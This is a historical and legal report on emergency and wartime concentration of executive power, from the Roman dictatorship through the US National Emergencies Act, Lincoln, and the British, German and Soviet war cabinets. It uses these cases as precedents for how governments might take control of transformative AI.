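# Emergency and wartime concentration of executive power as a precedent for AI

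## What is an emergency power, and why does it matter for AI?

An emergency power is an authority that a government may use only in a crisis or after formally declaring an emergency. It usually belongs to the executive, the part of government that carries out decisions, which includes the president or prime minister, the ministers, and the agencies under them. An emergency power lets the executive close a border, send in troops or freeze a bank account without the vote or court order it would ordinarily need. In an abstract that appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Braver & Somin on Emergency Powers* (2026), the law professors Joshua Braver and Ilya Somin write that many American emergency powers have turned over time into "near-blank checks" for the executive.

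Most countries have emergency powers and have used them. At least 137 countries declared a state of emergency between 1985 and 2014, according to *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, a chapter of the book *State of Emergency*. Elizabeth Goitein, who directs the national security program at the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, sets out the usual case for such powers in a 2025 essay (*The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*). Legislators cannot foresee every crisis when they write ordinary law, and a two-chamber assembly may deliberate too slowly once a crisis comes. Emergency powers let a president act until the danger passes or Congress has time to respond.

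### The Roman dictatorship

The Roman Republic supplied the first model. Rome normally split its highest office between two consuls, who served for a year and could block each other. When Rome faced grave danger, one consul, usually on the Senate's advice, named a dictator, who outranked every other official, including the consuls. The appointment came with a stated task. Most early dictators fought a particular war, but others put down unrest or held elections while the consuls were away, and a few were appointed only to drive a ritual nail into a temple wall to ward off plague. Custom required the dictator to resign as soon as the task was done. The traditional account also limits the term to six months, but some recorded dictatorships do not fit that limit, and some historians doubt that it was a firm rule.

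Romans sometimes enforced these limits. In 363 BC Lucius Manlius Capitolinus, a dictator appointed to drive a ritual nail, began raising troops for a war against a neighboring people, the Hernici. Opponents made him resign before he could march, and he was prosecuted the following year. A dictator also needed the Senate's permission to draw money from the treasury. Roman historians recorded all this long after the early dictators had died, so the details are uncertain. A dictator was supposed to restore Rome to its condition before the crisis and then step down.

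The Roman dictatorship fell out of use at the end of the third century BC and stayed unused for about 120 years. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived it in 82 BC, after winning a civil war and taking Rome with his army. A popular assembly passed a law making him dictator to write laws and reconstitute the state. The same law gave him immunity for everything he had done and would do. Little of the old model survived. Sulla's army controlled Rome, so the assembly's vote was a formality. The task of reconstituting the state had no obvious end, and Sulla used the office to remake the constitution that earlier dictators had protected. He nevertheless stepped down by 79 BC.

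Julius Caesar went further in stages. He held the dictatorship for eleven days in 49 BC to run elections, held it again for about a year from 48, received a ten-year term in 46, and became dictator for life early in 44. Assassins killed him within weeks, and Mark Antony, his former deputy, got a law passed abolishing the office. Augustus, Rome's first emperor, already had enough power without the title of dictator, and he refused it when senators begged him to take it in 22 BC.

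### Delegated power, inherent power, decrees and martial law

Modern lawyers first ask where an emergency power comes from. Delegated power is authority that a legislature gives the executive by statute. The legislature sets the terms and can, at least in principle, take the power back. Inherent power is authority that an executive claims directly from the constitution.

The idea behind inherent power is older than the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers*, the philosopher John Locke held that the executive must sometimes act on its own discretion where existing law offers no remedy. He called this "prerogative" and did not limit it to wartime or urgent cases; it was enough that the act might serve the public good. The US Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Modern presidents have nonetheless claimed inherent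 ones more and more often, Goitein writes, and the Supreme Court has offered little guidance on whether such powers exist or how far they reach. The Court has made clear that Congress can restrict them when it acts within its own constitutional authority. A judge can check a delegated power against the statute that granted it, but often has no comparable text for judging a claim of inherent power.

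An emergency decree is a rule with the force of law that the executive issues without the ordinary legislative process. Italy's constitution, for example, allows the cabinet to issue decrees in cases of necessity and urgency, but each one lapses after 60 days unless parliament converts it into ordinary law. An American executive order is weaker because it must be supported by a statute or a constitutional provision.

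Under martial law, military commanders take over work that normally belongs to civilian government, above all policing and the courts. This differs from the use of troops under the Insurrection Act, a set of US laws passed between 1792 and 1874 that allows a president to send troops to suppress unrest or enforce the law. Under that act, civilian courts stay open and civilian law still applies. In 1866 the Supreme Court held that the army could not try a civilian where the ordinary courts were functioning. Morales-Doyle (2026), in *Trump Can't Use Emergency Powers to Interfere with Elections*, states that a US president has no power to declare martial law. Goitein wrote a year earlier that the president "likely" has none. The more cautious wording seems right because the Supreme Court has never directly decided the question.

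### Emergency rules in constitutions and in ordinary statutes

Countries also differ in where they put their emergency rules. The political theorists John Ferejohn and Pasquale Pasquino drew the standard distinction in *The Law of the Exception* (2004). In what they call the constitutional model, which descends from Rome, the constitution provides for a separate emergency regime and specifies who may declare an emergency, who then governs, and which ordinary rules stop applying. In the legislative model, the legislature passes ordinary statutes that delegate special and temporary powers to the executive instead of creating a separate regime, and the rest of the legal system continues to operate.

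France has emergency powers in both its constitution and an ordinary statute. Article 16 of the constitution allows the president, after consulting the prime minister, the heads of both chambers and the Constitutional Council, to take whatever measures are needed to meet a grave threat to the nation. Charles de Gaulle is the only president to have used it, in 1961, when generals in Algeria rebelled. Article 16 lacks one Roman safeguard, because the president both decides that the emergency exists and receives the powers. The government used the statute, a 1955 law on states of emergency, after the Paris attacks of November 2015.

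That choice fits Ferejohn and Pasquino's main observation that stable democracies have seldom used the emergency clauses in their constitutions and have preferred to legislate. Legislation keeps parliament involved and lets courts review what the executive does under a statute much as they review other executive actions. But an emergency statute is less conspicuous than a constitutional emergency. Its powers can come to look like ordinary law, and legislators may never repeal them.

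The United States relies almost entirely on the legislative model. The main exception is a constitutional clause that allows the government to suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a judge review one's detention, during a rebellion or invasion. Otherwise, presidents depend on statutes, and the most important one for this report is the National Emergencies Act of 1976 (NEA).

### How a US national emergency works

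Congress passed the National Emergencies Act (NEA) to bring order to emergency powers that had accumulated over nearly two centuries. The act sets out a procedure for activating powers in other statutes, and grants few powers of its own.

The president begins by declaring a national emergency. The National Emergencies Act (NEA) does not define the term, and Congress does not have to approve the declaration. At this point, the procedure requires only publication in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and a notice to Congress.

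The president must then name the statutes to be used, either in the declaration itself or in later executive orders. According to the text on GovInfo, the US government's publishing site, no emergency power is available "unless and until the President specifies the provisions of law" relied on. This lets courts and critics check an action against a specific law. To freeze assets, for example, the president must name a provision that permits it, and a court can ask whether it does.

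Goitein, using the Brennan Center's count, writes that a president's declaration of emergency unlocks 137 provisions. The center's earlier guide listed 136, but 13 of those needed a declaration by Congress, which left 123 for the president alone (Brennan Center, 2019). The total reveals little about how much power a declaration confers, because the provisions vary widely and some require extra findings before a president can use them. Goitein lists powers to take over or shut down communications facilities and to control domestic transportation. In *Our national non-emergencies, or A Panegyric to Orwell*, an essay for the Pacific Legal Foundation, a libertarian law firm, Nixon (2025) identifies one provision that suspends the ban on testing chemical and biological weapons on human subjects and another that lets the Army waive dental charges for reservists.

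The total also leaves out some powers a president can use in a crisis. The Insurrection Act and the Alien Enemies Act of 1798 are both outside the NEA, and neither requires a declaration of national emergency. The Alien Enemies Act lets a president detain and deport citizens of an enemy nation in wartime.

An emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the Federal Register, according to PolicyRisk's 2026 summary of the law. The president must also report to Congress every six months on spending under the emergency. The yearly deadline resembles a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. But the president, who holds the emergency power, also decides whether to renew it, and some emergencies have run for decades.

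Congress can end an emergency sooner. Each chamber must meet at least every six months to consider a vote on ending it, according to the text on GovInfo. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) describes fast-track rules meant to let a simple majority force a final vote. Under the original 1976 design, simple majorities in both chambers could end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president for signature.

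The Supreme Court upset this arrangement in 1983, when it held in *INS v. Chadha*, an immigration case, that Congress cannot take legislative action without presenting the measure to the president. As Nixon explains, Congress lost the check it had reserved for itself, but the president kept the powers Congress had handed over. Congress later amended the NEA to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

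At full attendance, overriding a veto takes 290 of the 435 representatives and 67 of the 100 senators, so a president can keep an emergency going with the support of just 34 senators. This happened in 2019, when Donald Trump declared an emergency to build a wall on the Mexican border after Congress had refused the money. Majorities in both chambers voted to end the emergency, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. *The Sweeping Presidential Powers Allowed by National Emergencies*, by the Washington watchdog group POGO, counts only one national emergency that Congress has managed to end since 1976. A note to the statute on GovInfo records an April 2023 law terminating the COVID-19 emergency, which was then three years old. President Biden signed that law, so Congress did not have to override a veto.

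### The question for AI

The NEA also illustrates the narrowing of control, meaning a fall in the number of people who must agree to a major decision. To pass an ordinary statute at full attendance, a president normally needs 218 representatives and 51 senators, and often 60 senators because of the Senate's rules on debate. The president can declare a national emergency without anyone else's agreement. The earlier Congresses that wrote the 137 provisions did agree to the use of these powers, but they did so in advance, for crises they could not describe. Even a decision that one person can take alone usually depends on the cooperation of many others, because officials have to carry out the orders and judges may block them.

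Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy, science and military power on the scale of the industrial revolution. If it arrives, somebody will decide who may build and run the strongest systems and what to use them for, and those decisions could matter more than most that governments make. A person or small group with sole control of such systems might gain an advantage over rival states, and also over the legislature, courts and voters that are supposed to check their power.

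It matters how governments would handle the arrival of advanced AI. They might use their normal institutions, with legislators passing statutes after public debate, agencies writing detailed rules under them, and courts hearing challenges from companies and citizens. Or a head of government might declare an emergency, or claim inherent power, and settle the main questions with a few advisers. The second approach could be better if the danger were real and the legislature too slow, which is the same reasoning that led Romans to appoint dictators. Some of the legal means already exist, since US statutes let presidents direct private industry and restrict foreign transactions, and these statutes might apply to AI companies.

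Most Roman dictators gave up their powers quickly, and the consuls and the Senate were still there to take over again. Emergency control of transformative AI might be harder to hand back. A government that used a temporary power to take charge of the strongest systems could end the emergency with such a large advantage that it no longer needed that power, much as Augustus did not need the dictatorship.

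## Why does power move to the executive in a crisis?

In a crisis, other people often hand power to a leader, as Roman consuls did when they named a dictator who outranked them. Power moves to the executive partly because of how executives are organized and partly because of what legislators, judges and voters want while the danger lasts.

### Speed, information and command

One person can act before an assembly meets. Congress was out of session when Confederate forces attacked Fort Sumter in April 1861. Within about a week, Abraham Lincoln had called up 75,000 militiamen and ordered a blockade of Southern ports. When a president acts first, Congress must also gather a majority to stop the action, as James Wallner points out in an essay summarized in *Congress and Foreign Affairs* (2020), a collection from the Washington think tank R Street. By the time Congress met in July 1861, members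 who disliked the blockade would have had to call off part of a war already under way.

The executive also knows more, or seems to. Diplomats, soldiers and intelligence agencies report to it, and legislators mostly see what it chooses to show them. In August 1964 Lyndon Johnson's administration told Congress that North Vietnamese boats had twice attacked American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. Congress voted almost unanimously to let Johnson use force. The second attack almost certainly never happened. An executive can therefore gain power from being the main source of information even when the information is wrong.

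Unity of command means one person gives the final orders, so different parts of an army or a government do not work against each other. Britain and France fought most of the First World War under separate commanders. In March 1918 a German offensive threatened to split their armies. The French were worried about Paris, and the British about the Channel ports. Within days the two governments appointed one general, Ferdinand Foch, to coordinate both armies.

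### Why legislators, judges and voters go along

Legislators may prefer not to decide, because voting for a war that goes badly or against one that goes well can end a career. In October 2002 Congress authorized George W. Bush to use force against Iraq if he judged it necessary, which left the choice with him. Several senators who voted yes later said they had meant to strengthen his position in negotiations.

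According to PoliSciData's summary of *War and Responsibility*, an article in the *American Political Science Review*, lawmakers support interventions in private or in speeches while avoiding formal votes, and presidents often launch small interventions alone because that suits lawmakers who want no share of the blame. The article also argues that legislators influence war more than most people assume. One likely reason is that a president who acts alone takes all the blame. That would help explain why Barack Obama asked Congress to approve strikes on Syria in 2013, risking defeat, rather than trying to act without a vote.

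Judges also hesitate to overrule the executive in a crisis, because they know less about the danger and do not want to block a measure that might prevent an attack. In 1944 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast, largely because a majority accepted the army's claim of military necessity. Courts do sometimes rule against governments in emergencies, however.

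Public support for a leader tends to rise when the country comes under attack. George W. Bush's approval rating in Gallup's polls went from 51% just before September 11, 2001 to 90% two weeks later. Opposing a popular leader at such a moment is risky. The House of Representatives approved the use of force that month by 420 votes to 1. The one dissenter, Barbara Lee of California, faced death threats and vilification for several years, according to a *Los Angeles Times* report quoted in Political Wire's *The Only Lawmaker to Vote Against the War in Afghanistan* (2021).

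Some of this deference is sincere. A speaker in the Niskanen Center's *How the President Gained War Powers* traces it to the years around the Spanish-American War of 1898, when even members of the opposition party began to call deferring to the commander in chief a duty. Deference can also wear off. According to LSE USAPP's *Wars can strengthen U.S. Presidents' policy gains in Congress* (2017), the Iraq war turned from a political asset into a liability in 2006, when Bush's party lost both chambers.

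### Hamilton's case for an energetic executive

Alexander Hamilton saw much of this as a reason to want a strong executive. In *The Federalist 23* (1787), one of his newspaper essays urging Americans to ratify the Constitution, he argued that the powers needed for defense "ought to exist without limitation" because nobody can foresee every danger a nation will face or what it will need to meet those dangers.

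Hamilton wrote that line to defend the whole federal government, including Congress, against people who wanted to leave more power with the states, though defenders of presidential power can easily borrow it. He also wrote that people should reject any government whose structure made it unsafe to trust with such powers. Unforeseeable danger is a reason for a government to have broad powers, but it does not show that one person should hold them.

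In *The Federalist 70* (1788), Hamilton argues separately for a single executive. He wrote that decision, activity, secrecy and dispatch (speed) come more easily to one person than to several, and that they weaken as the number grows. A country could lose these qualities by splitting the top office between equals, as Rome did with its consuls, or by making a leader obtain the consent of a council. A faction on the council could paralyze the government. Even without a faction, ordinary disagreement would make the executive slow and feeble, which Hamilton thought most dangerous in war.

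He also argued that a single executive is easier to hold responsible. A leader with a council can always claim that the council overruled him, and the public cannot tell whom to blame. He thought a small group was no safer than one person, because six to twelve people can easily conspire and have more influence together than any one of them has alone. In his view, a group protects liberty only when it is too large for its members to conspire easily.

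Hamilton relied on the public to watch the single executive closely, which it cannot do when leaders govern in secret with a handful of advisers, as they often do in emergencies. He also wanted the executive to act quickly on decisions that a legislature had debated slowly. In a legislature, he wrote, quick decisions do harm more often than good, because disagreement makes members deliberate and restrains the majority.

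### Madison's warning

James Madison, who had written many of the *Federalist* essays alongside Hamilton, clashed with him in 1793 after George Washington declared the United States neutral in a war between Britain and France. Hamilton defended the proclamation partly by arguing that the powers of war and treaty-making were executive by nature. In *Helvidius Nos. 1, 2, and 4* (1793), Madison replied that an executive carries out existing laws, while declaring war replaces peacetime laws with wartime ones, which is a legislature's job. He thought the Constitution allowed a president who saw a reason for war only to call Congress together and inform it.

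Madison also argued that the executive has a motive to go to war. The executive directs the army that war creates, spends the public money that war releases, hands out the additional offices and honors, and collects the glory. Madison called war "the true nurse of executive aggrandizement." He concluded that the executive should not decide whether there is good cause to fight, because "the trust and the temptation would be too great for any one man." He meant ordinary office-holders, since a constitution cannot count on getting an exceptional one.

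The Tenth Amendment Center, a group that campaigns for limits on federal power, quotes another passage from the first Helvidius essay, in which Madison applied the rule to continuing and ending a war as well as starting one. The same reasoning is an argument against letting presidents renew their own emergencies, which the National Emergencies Act allows.

Hamilton himself had already warned in *Federalist 8* (1787) that war strengthens the executive at the legislature's expense, and that states living in constant fear of war would drift toward monarchy. His arguments are easier to combine with Madison's than their quarrel suggests, because Hamilton's best points concern who should run a war and Madison's concern who should decide whether to go to war.

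Madison's argument depends only on leaders expecting to gain from war, and they often expect wars to go better than they do. It can therefore hold even though some wars badly damage the leaders who fight them, as Korea, Vietnam and Iraq did to Presidents Truman, Johnson and George W. Bush. Johnson even played down the scale of the fighting in Vietnam because he feared that Congress would use the war's cost as a reason to refuse his domestic program.

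### Did Congress follow wartime presidents?

For a long time, the evidence that war strengthens presidents was mostly stories about the remarkable things wartime presidents had done. These stories prove little without a comparison to peacetime presidents, who have also done remarkable things. The political scientists William Howell, Saul Jackman and Jon Rogowski set out to make that comparison in *The Wartime President* (2013).

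One theory starts from the premise that most policies have both national and local effects. The president answers to the whole country and cares mainly about the national effects, while a legislator has to weigh them against the effects on one district or state. War makes legislators give the national effects more weight, which brings them closer to the president's position. It also makes them depend more on the executive branch, which knows more than they do about those effects.

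Suppose a cut in farm subsidies benefits the country by 4 points but harms a legislator's district by 6. A legislator who weighs the two equally scores the cut at 2 − 3 = −1 and votes no. If war raises the weight on the national result to 70%, the score becomes 2.8 − 1.8 = +1, and the legislator votes yes, even though neither the policy nor the legislator's knowledge of it has changed.

To test the theory, the researchers used votes in Congress to estimate each member's position on a left-right scale, then compared those positions before and after a war began. For 2001, they split the votes of a single Congress at October, when the war in Afghanistan started. Almost the same people sat in Congress throughout, so newly elected members could not explain a shift. If war made no difference, members' positions should have stayed roughly the same.

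Most members instead became more conservative, which brought them closer to Bush. After Pearl Harbor, under the Democrat Franklin Roosevelt, members moved left, according to Brookings' *Book Launch Event*, a summary of the book. Howell and Rogowski (2013), in *War, the Presidency, and Legislative Voting Behavior*, also found a shift toward the president at the start of the First World War, but no clear shift at the start of the Korean or Vietnam wars. The book reports only limited effects for the 1991 Gulf War. When wars ended, members generally moved away from the president, even after Korea and Vietnam.

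The movement after September 11 was larger in votes on purely domestic laws than in foreign policy. That fits the theory, because presidents already tend to get their way abroad and have more to gain at home. Jackman's *War, presidential action, and congressional reaction* (2012) also describes an analysis of budgets from 1933 to 2006, in which Congress kept closer to presidents' spending requests during wars. The book finds this effect stronger for domestic agencies than for defense.

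Howell and Rogowski (2013), in *During wartime, Congress is more willing to defer to the president*, call the domestic shift of 2001 "substantively large." They measure it on an ideological scale, which is hard to translate into laws. A rougher count by Sarah Binder, a scholar of Congress who spoke at the Brookings event, better shows the shift's practical limits. Congress dealt successfully with about 95% of the major issues that the attacks had put on its agenda. About half of the other domestic issues on its agenda, including prescription drugs and patients' rights, were still unresolved when that Congress ended. Bush gained a great deal on matters connected to the attacks and much less elsewhere. His plan to change Social Security failed in his second term, while American troops were fighting in two countries.

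Binder also doubted the explanation, because members might have followed the president out of party loyalty or fear of blame after a horrific attack, without caring any more than before about national results. Jackman replied that party control had a large effect in their models but did not remove the effect of war. This answers the objection about party loyalty, but it does not show whether members changed their priorities or only feared the voters.

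A 2024 draft, *War's Effects on Legislative Voting Behavior*, raises a more basic problem with before-and-after comparisons, which assume that a war arrives independently of what legislators were already doing and affects them all alike. If either assumption is wrong, the comparison may not isolate the effect of war. There are also few wars to compare, and two of the clearest shifts followed surprise attacks on American soil. The results are better evidence that a shocking attack can bring Congress into line with a president than that war in general does so.

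Power may also move to the executive without a war. Dwight Eisenhower tried repeatedly to get education reforms through Congress and failed. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellites in late 1957, he presented education as a way to keep up with Soviet science, and Congress soon agreed. On this account, a rival's technical success had turned education from a largely local issue into a national one.

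### Which decisions had to be made in hours?

Some crises leave only minutes or hours to respond. A long-range missile takes about half an hour to travel between continents, so a president warned of one has less time than that to act. On the morning of September 11, officials at the national air traffic command center decided themselves, without waiting for the president, to order every civilian aircraft over the United States to land, and about 4,500 did so safely. Epidemics allow a little longer, but if cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them about fivefold.

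Many other crisis decisions took longer. Roosevelt signed the order that led to the removal of Japanese Americans ten weeks after Pearl Harbor. Bush's administration began planning for a war in Iraq in late 2001 and invaded in March 2003. In both cases a small group settled the main questions over weeks or months, so lack of time cannot explain why the group was so small. Even Lincoln had some choice. He called Congress back three days after the attack on Fort Sumter, but he set the meeting for July 4, eleven weeks later.

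Legislatures can also move quickly. Congress declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor, and it approved the use of force three days after September 11. But frightened legislators acting this quickly may simply approve what the executive proposes, and Hamilton thought this kind of haste harmful in a legislature.

Secrecy is a better reason than speed for keeping some slow decisions among a few people. The planners of the 1944 Normandy landings had many months, but they could not debate the date and place in public. The need to keep the details of an operation secret is a much weaker reason to keep a legislature out of the decision to go to war. The argument from speed is strongest for the first response to a crisis and weakens once an assembly has had time to meet.

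Elaine Scarry, who teaches literature at Harvard, challenges even the claim that a fast response requires one person to decide. In *Thinking in an Emergency* (2011), she argues that people can do much of their thinking beforehand and turn it into shared habits. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation, one of her examples, a bystander can act at once because doctors worked out the steps years earlier and taught them to the public. Rural communities in Saskatchewan sign agreements to help each other in a disaster, so nobody has to negotiate during one. Switzerland built nuclear shelters for its whole population, while other countries concentrated on protecting their leaders.

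Scarry sees constitutional rules, such as the requirement that Congress declare war, as emergency procedures that people designed in advance and should follow in a crisis. Scarry objects to nuclear weapons partly because they let one leader kill millions of people without a declaration of war from Congress.

A legislature can decide in advance how to meet at short notice, how to vote remotely, and which members may approve temporary measures until the rest arrive. The obvious objection is Hamilton's point that dangers can be unforeseeable. Drills work for resuscitation because one cardiac arrest is much like another, and a new kind of crisis may fit no drill. But rules like these can settle who must agree without settling what they should do, so they would help in any crisis that leaves people time to confer, though not in one where machines act faster than people can react.

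Preparation does not by itself spread power. The United States has rehearsed the launch of its nuclear weapons for decades, and the procedure is very fast. More than one officer is needed to carry out a launch, but the president can order one without anyone else's agreement.

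## How few people decided in past wars?

Few wartime leaders have been as free to act alone as an American president is with nuclear weapons. Most needed someone else to agree, though usually far fewer people than in peacetime.

Deciding whom to count takes some judgment, so the figures below are approximate. They include ministers who could bring down the government by resigning, even where no rule gives ministers a veto, but exclude advisers whom the leader may ignore. The figures for legislatures assume full attendance.

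| Case | Agreement needed before | Agreement needed during | Who could remove the people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, April to July 1861 | The president and more than 100 members of Congress | The president | Congress, by impeachment, once it met |
| Britain, from December 1916 | Most of a cabinet of 23 | Most of a War Cabinet of 5 | The House of Commons |
| Britain, from May 1940 | Most of a peacetime cabinet of more than 20 | Most of a War Cabinet of 5 | The House of Commons |
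| Germany, from August 1916 | The emperor and chancellor, plus about 200 members of parliament for laws and money | 2 generals and the emperor, who seldom refused them | The emperor |
| Soviet Union, from June 1941 | A Politburo of 9 on paper, Stalin in practice | A committee of 5 on paper, Stalin in practice | Nobody, short of a coup |
| United States, price and wage controls, October 1942 | The president and 267 members of Congress | The president, within a statute | Congress, by impeachment, or the voters in 1944 |

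### Lincoln's eleven weeks without Congress

Congress was not due to meet until December 1861, according to the Library of Congress's page on *Lincoln's Message to Congress*. Lincoln ran the war without it until a special session in July. His call for militia had a clear basis in a 1795 law, which let a president summon the militia against a rebellion too strong for the courts, but the legal basis for his next measures was weaker.

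On April 19 Lincoln ordered a blockade of the ports of seven Southern states, and eight days later he added Virginia and North Carolina. A blockade is an act of war that lets a navy seize ships, including those of neutral countries, so the order was hard to reconcile with Congress's power to declare war. In the April 19 order, *A Proclamation*, Lincoln said the blockade would last until Congress had met and considered the rebellion, or until the rebellion ended.

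On May 3 Lincoln called for about 42,000 volunteers to serve three years, and he enlarged the regular army by about 22,700 men and the navy by 18,000. Raising armies is a power of Congress. In his *July 4th Message to Congress*, Lincoln left open whether these measures were "strictly legal" and said he had trusted Congress to ratify them. He added that he had done nothing that Congress could not have done.

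Lincoln also spent money that Congress had not voted, which the Constitution forbids. On a Sunday in late April, with Washington's mail and telegraph cut, he gathered the heads of all the departments. With their unanimous agreement, he ordered naval officers to buy or charter seventeen ships and had the Treasury advance $2 million, without security, to three private citizens in New York for military needs. Private messengers carried the orders to the coast by way of Ohio and the northern lakes. In a *Special Message* to Congress a year later, Lincoln explained that the departments had employed so many disloyal people that he could not safely work through officials alone.

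Lincoln sent that message because the House had just censured Simon Cameron, his former secretary of war, for giving a private agent control of large sums. Lincoln replied that he and the other department heads were at least as responsible as Cameron, and that he knew of no dollar lost or wasted. The ships had sailed a year before the censure, so the House could criticize the people involved but could not stop the sailing.

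### Merryman and the later approval by Congress

On April 27 Lincoln authorized Winfield Scott, the army's commanding general, to suspend habeas corpus along the military line between Philadelphia and Washington. A mob had attacked Union troops in Baltimore, and saboteurs had burned railroad bridges north of the city. Scott could use the power himself or through the officer in command where troops met resistance, so a local commander could decide to hold someone without a judge's review.

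*Lincoln, Taney, and Ex parte Merryman*, by the law professor Steve Vladeck, recounts the resulting court case. At about two in the morning on May 25, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland cavalry officer whom they suspected of helping to destroy the bridges. His lawyers went to Roger Taney, the chief justice, who ordered General George Cadwalader to bring the prisoner to court. Cadwalader sent an aide to read out a refusal. Taney then sent a marshal to serve Cadwalader with papers for contempt of court, but soldiers at Fort McHenry would not let him in. The marshal had the legal right to raise a posse, but Taney accepted that the army would overpower it.

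Taney ruled that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Ex parte Merryman*, he did not order Merryman's release but sent his opinion to Lincoln so that the president could decide how to comply. Lincoln neither complied nor appealed. In his July message he asked whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted to avoid breaking that one. He then denied breaking any law, arguing that the Constitution does not specify who may suspend habeas corpus and that a rebellion might prevent Congress from meeting.

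That last argument fits late April, when Washington was nearly cut off, better than late May, when Merryman was arrested. By then, troops had reached the capital and had occupied Baltimore for twelve days. The army handed Merryman over to the civil authorities in July, and prosecutors charged him with treason but never tried him.

Congress approved most of what Lincoln had done. A law of August 6, 1861, which Justia reproduces in part, made his orders about the army, navy, militia and volunteers as valid as if Congress had authorized them beforehand. The provision does not mention habeas corpus, and Vladeck notes that lawyers still disagree about whether it covered the suspension. Congress explicitly gave the president the power to suspend habeas corpus in 1863. Vladeck also suggests that both men could have been right, because older statutes on suppressing insurrections may already have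 allowed Lincoln's response to the violence in Baltimore.

By August the enlistments were as hard to undo as the blockade. The Union had just lost the first large battle of the war, at Bull Run in Virginia. A member of Congress who thought the enlistments illegal could hardly vote to send the soldiers home.

### The Prize Cases and Milligan

Before Congress met, the navy seized merchants' ships, and the merchants sued to get them back. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Lincoln, five to four, in *The Prize Cases* (1863). The majority accepted that a president cannot start a war, but held that he must meet a war others have started "without waiting for Congress to baptize it with a name." It also held that the president decides whether a rebellion is large enough to count as a war.

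The four dissenters replied that a civil war exists in law only once Congress recognizes it, which requires both the legislature and the executive to agree. They accepted that the 1795 law let Lincoln use all his forces against the rebels until Congress met, but said he could not treat everyone living in the South as an enemy and take the property of loyal citizens there. They would have returned every ship seized for breaking the blockade, or as enemy property, before July 13, 1861, when Congress passed a law recognizing the war. The justices therefore disagreed mainly about whether one person, in responding to an attack, may also change the legal position of millions of people.

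The Supreme Court took up military trials of civilians only after the Civil War was over, too late to restrain anyone during it. An army commission in Indiana had sentenced Lambdin Milligan, a civilian, to death in 1864. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), the Court ruled against military trials of civilians where ordinary courts are open, and Milligan went free. All nine justices ruled for him, including all five who had supported Lincoln in 1863. A majority of five also held that even Congress could not have authorized the trial. The Court wrote that it could consider the question calmly "now that the public safety is assured."

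### Britain's war cabinets

A British prime minister has no fixed term and needs the support of the House of Commons, so wartime Britain could put a very small group in charge and still replace it.

By 1916 Herbert Asquith's cabinet had 23 members, partly because the war had created new ministries. Critics found it cumbersome and thought Asquith indecisive, according to *David Lloyd George introduces minuted cabinet meetings and instigates the Cabinet Office* (2016), an article on the British government's history blog. In December, David Lloyd George, the secretary for war, pressed for a three-man committee to run the war. Asquith agreed, changed his mind, and had to resign within days. Lloyd George replaced him and formed a War Cabinet of five. Only one of them, the chancellor of the exchequer Andrew Bonar Law, ran a large department. The foreign secretary and the ministers for the army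 and navy were not members but attended when called.

Lloyd George also had a secretary take minutes, which no cabinet had done before. Ministers had sometimes left Asquith's meetings with different ideas of what they had decided. The minutes partly address Hamilton's complaint that nobody can tell whom to blame for a council's decisions, although the public could not read them during the war.

Some decisions soon moved to smaller groups. In June 1917 Lloyd George and three colleagues formed a committee on war strategy. From the spring of 1918 he met Alfred Milner, by then secretary for war, and the army's chief of staff before War Cabinet meetings, so the three of them could settle matters before the rest arrived.

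The political scientist Harold Laski thought the War Cabinet succeeded partly because Bonar Law was loyal to Lloyd George. Bonar Law led the Conservatives, and Lloyd George, who had split his own Liberal Party, could not govern without their votes. So Bonar Law, one of the War Cabinet's five members, could probably have ended the government by leaving it. The government survived a Commons vote by 293 to 106 in May 1918, after a general accused Lloyd George of misleading Parliament about the army's strength. A peacetime cabinet of twenty returned in November 1919, according to The National Archives' *Cabinet Minutes and Papers*.

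Neville Chamberlain formed a War Cabinet of nine when the Second World War began. In May 1940, after a failed campaign in Norway, he won a vote in the Commons by 281 to 200, but dozens of his own side voted against him or abstained. The Labour Party then refused to join a coalition under him, and he resigned. His successor, Winston Churchill, formed a War Cabinet of five, two of them from Labour, and also made himself minister of defense.

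Within three weeks these five had to decide whether Britain should keep fighting. With France collapsing, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wanted to find out whether Italy would mediate a peace. Churchill opposed this, and they argued for three days. Churchill then spoke to about 25 ministers outside the War Cabinet, who cheered his refusal to negotiate, and he returned to the smaller group in a much stronger position. He had brought in the other ministers because it helped him, though nobody had required him to and Halifax could not have stopped him.

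Britain's Parliament kept sitting throughout the Second World War, sometimes in borrowed rooms after bombs destroyed the Commons chamber. In July 1942, after defeats in North Africa, members debated a motion of no confidence in Churchill's government and rejected it by 475 votes to 25.

### Germany's generals and Stalin's committee

In imperial Germany the emperor appointed both the chancellor and the army's leaders, and parliament could dismiss neither. In August 1916 Wilhelm II put Paul von Hindenburg in charge of the Supreme Command, the army's headquarters, with Erich Ludendorff as his deputy. The two generals had no legal authority over civilian policy, but they gained power over it, largely by threatening to resign. The threats worked because Hindenburg was so popular that the emperor did not dare lose him.

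In January 1917 the generals joined the navy's leaders in demanding that submarines sink merchant ships without warning, including neutral ones. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had resisted this because he feared it would bring the United States into the war. He gave way, the emperor signed the order, and the United States declared war in April. In July the generals again threatened to resign unless Bethmann Hollweg left office, and he did. Parliament voted 212 to 126 that month for a negotiated peace, but the vote did not change how the war was fought.

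Parliament still had some power over laws and money. In late 1916, when the generals wanted a law to direct men into war work, members made them accept workers' committees in the larger factories. But only the emperor could remove the generals. He dismissed Ludendorff in October 1918, four weeks after Ludendorff had told the government to seek an armistice.

The Soviet State Defense Committee was at first the same size as Churchill's War Cabinet. Joseph Stalin and four others formed it on June 30, 1941, eight days after Germany invaded. Its founding decree gave it all the power of the state and required every citizen and every party, government and military body to obey it. It issued nearly 10,000 orders in about four years, usually without formal meetings or minutes.

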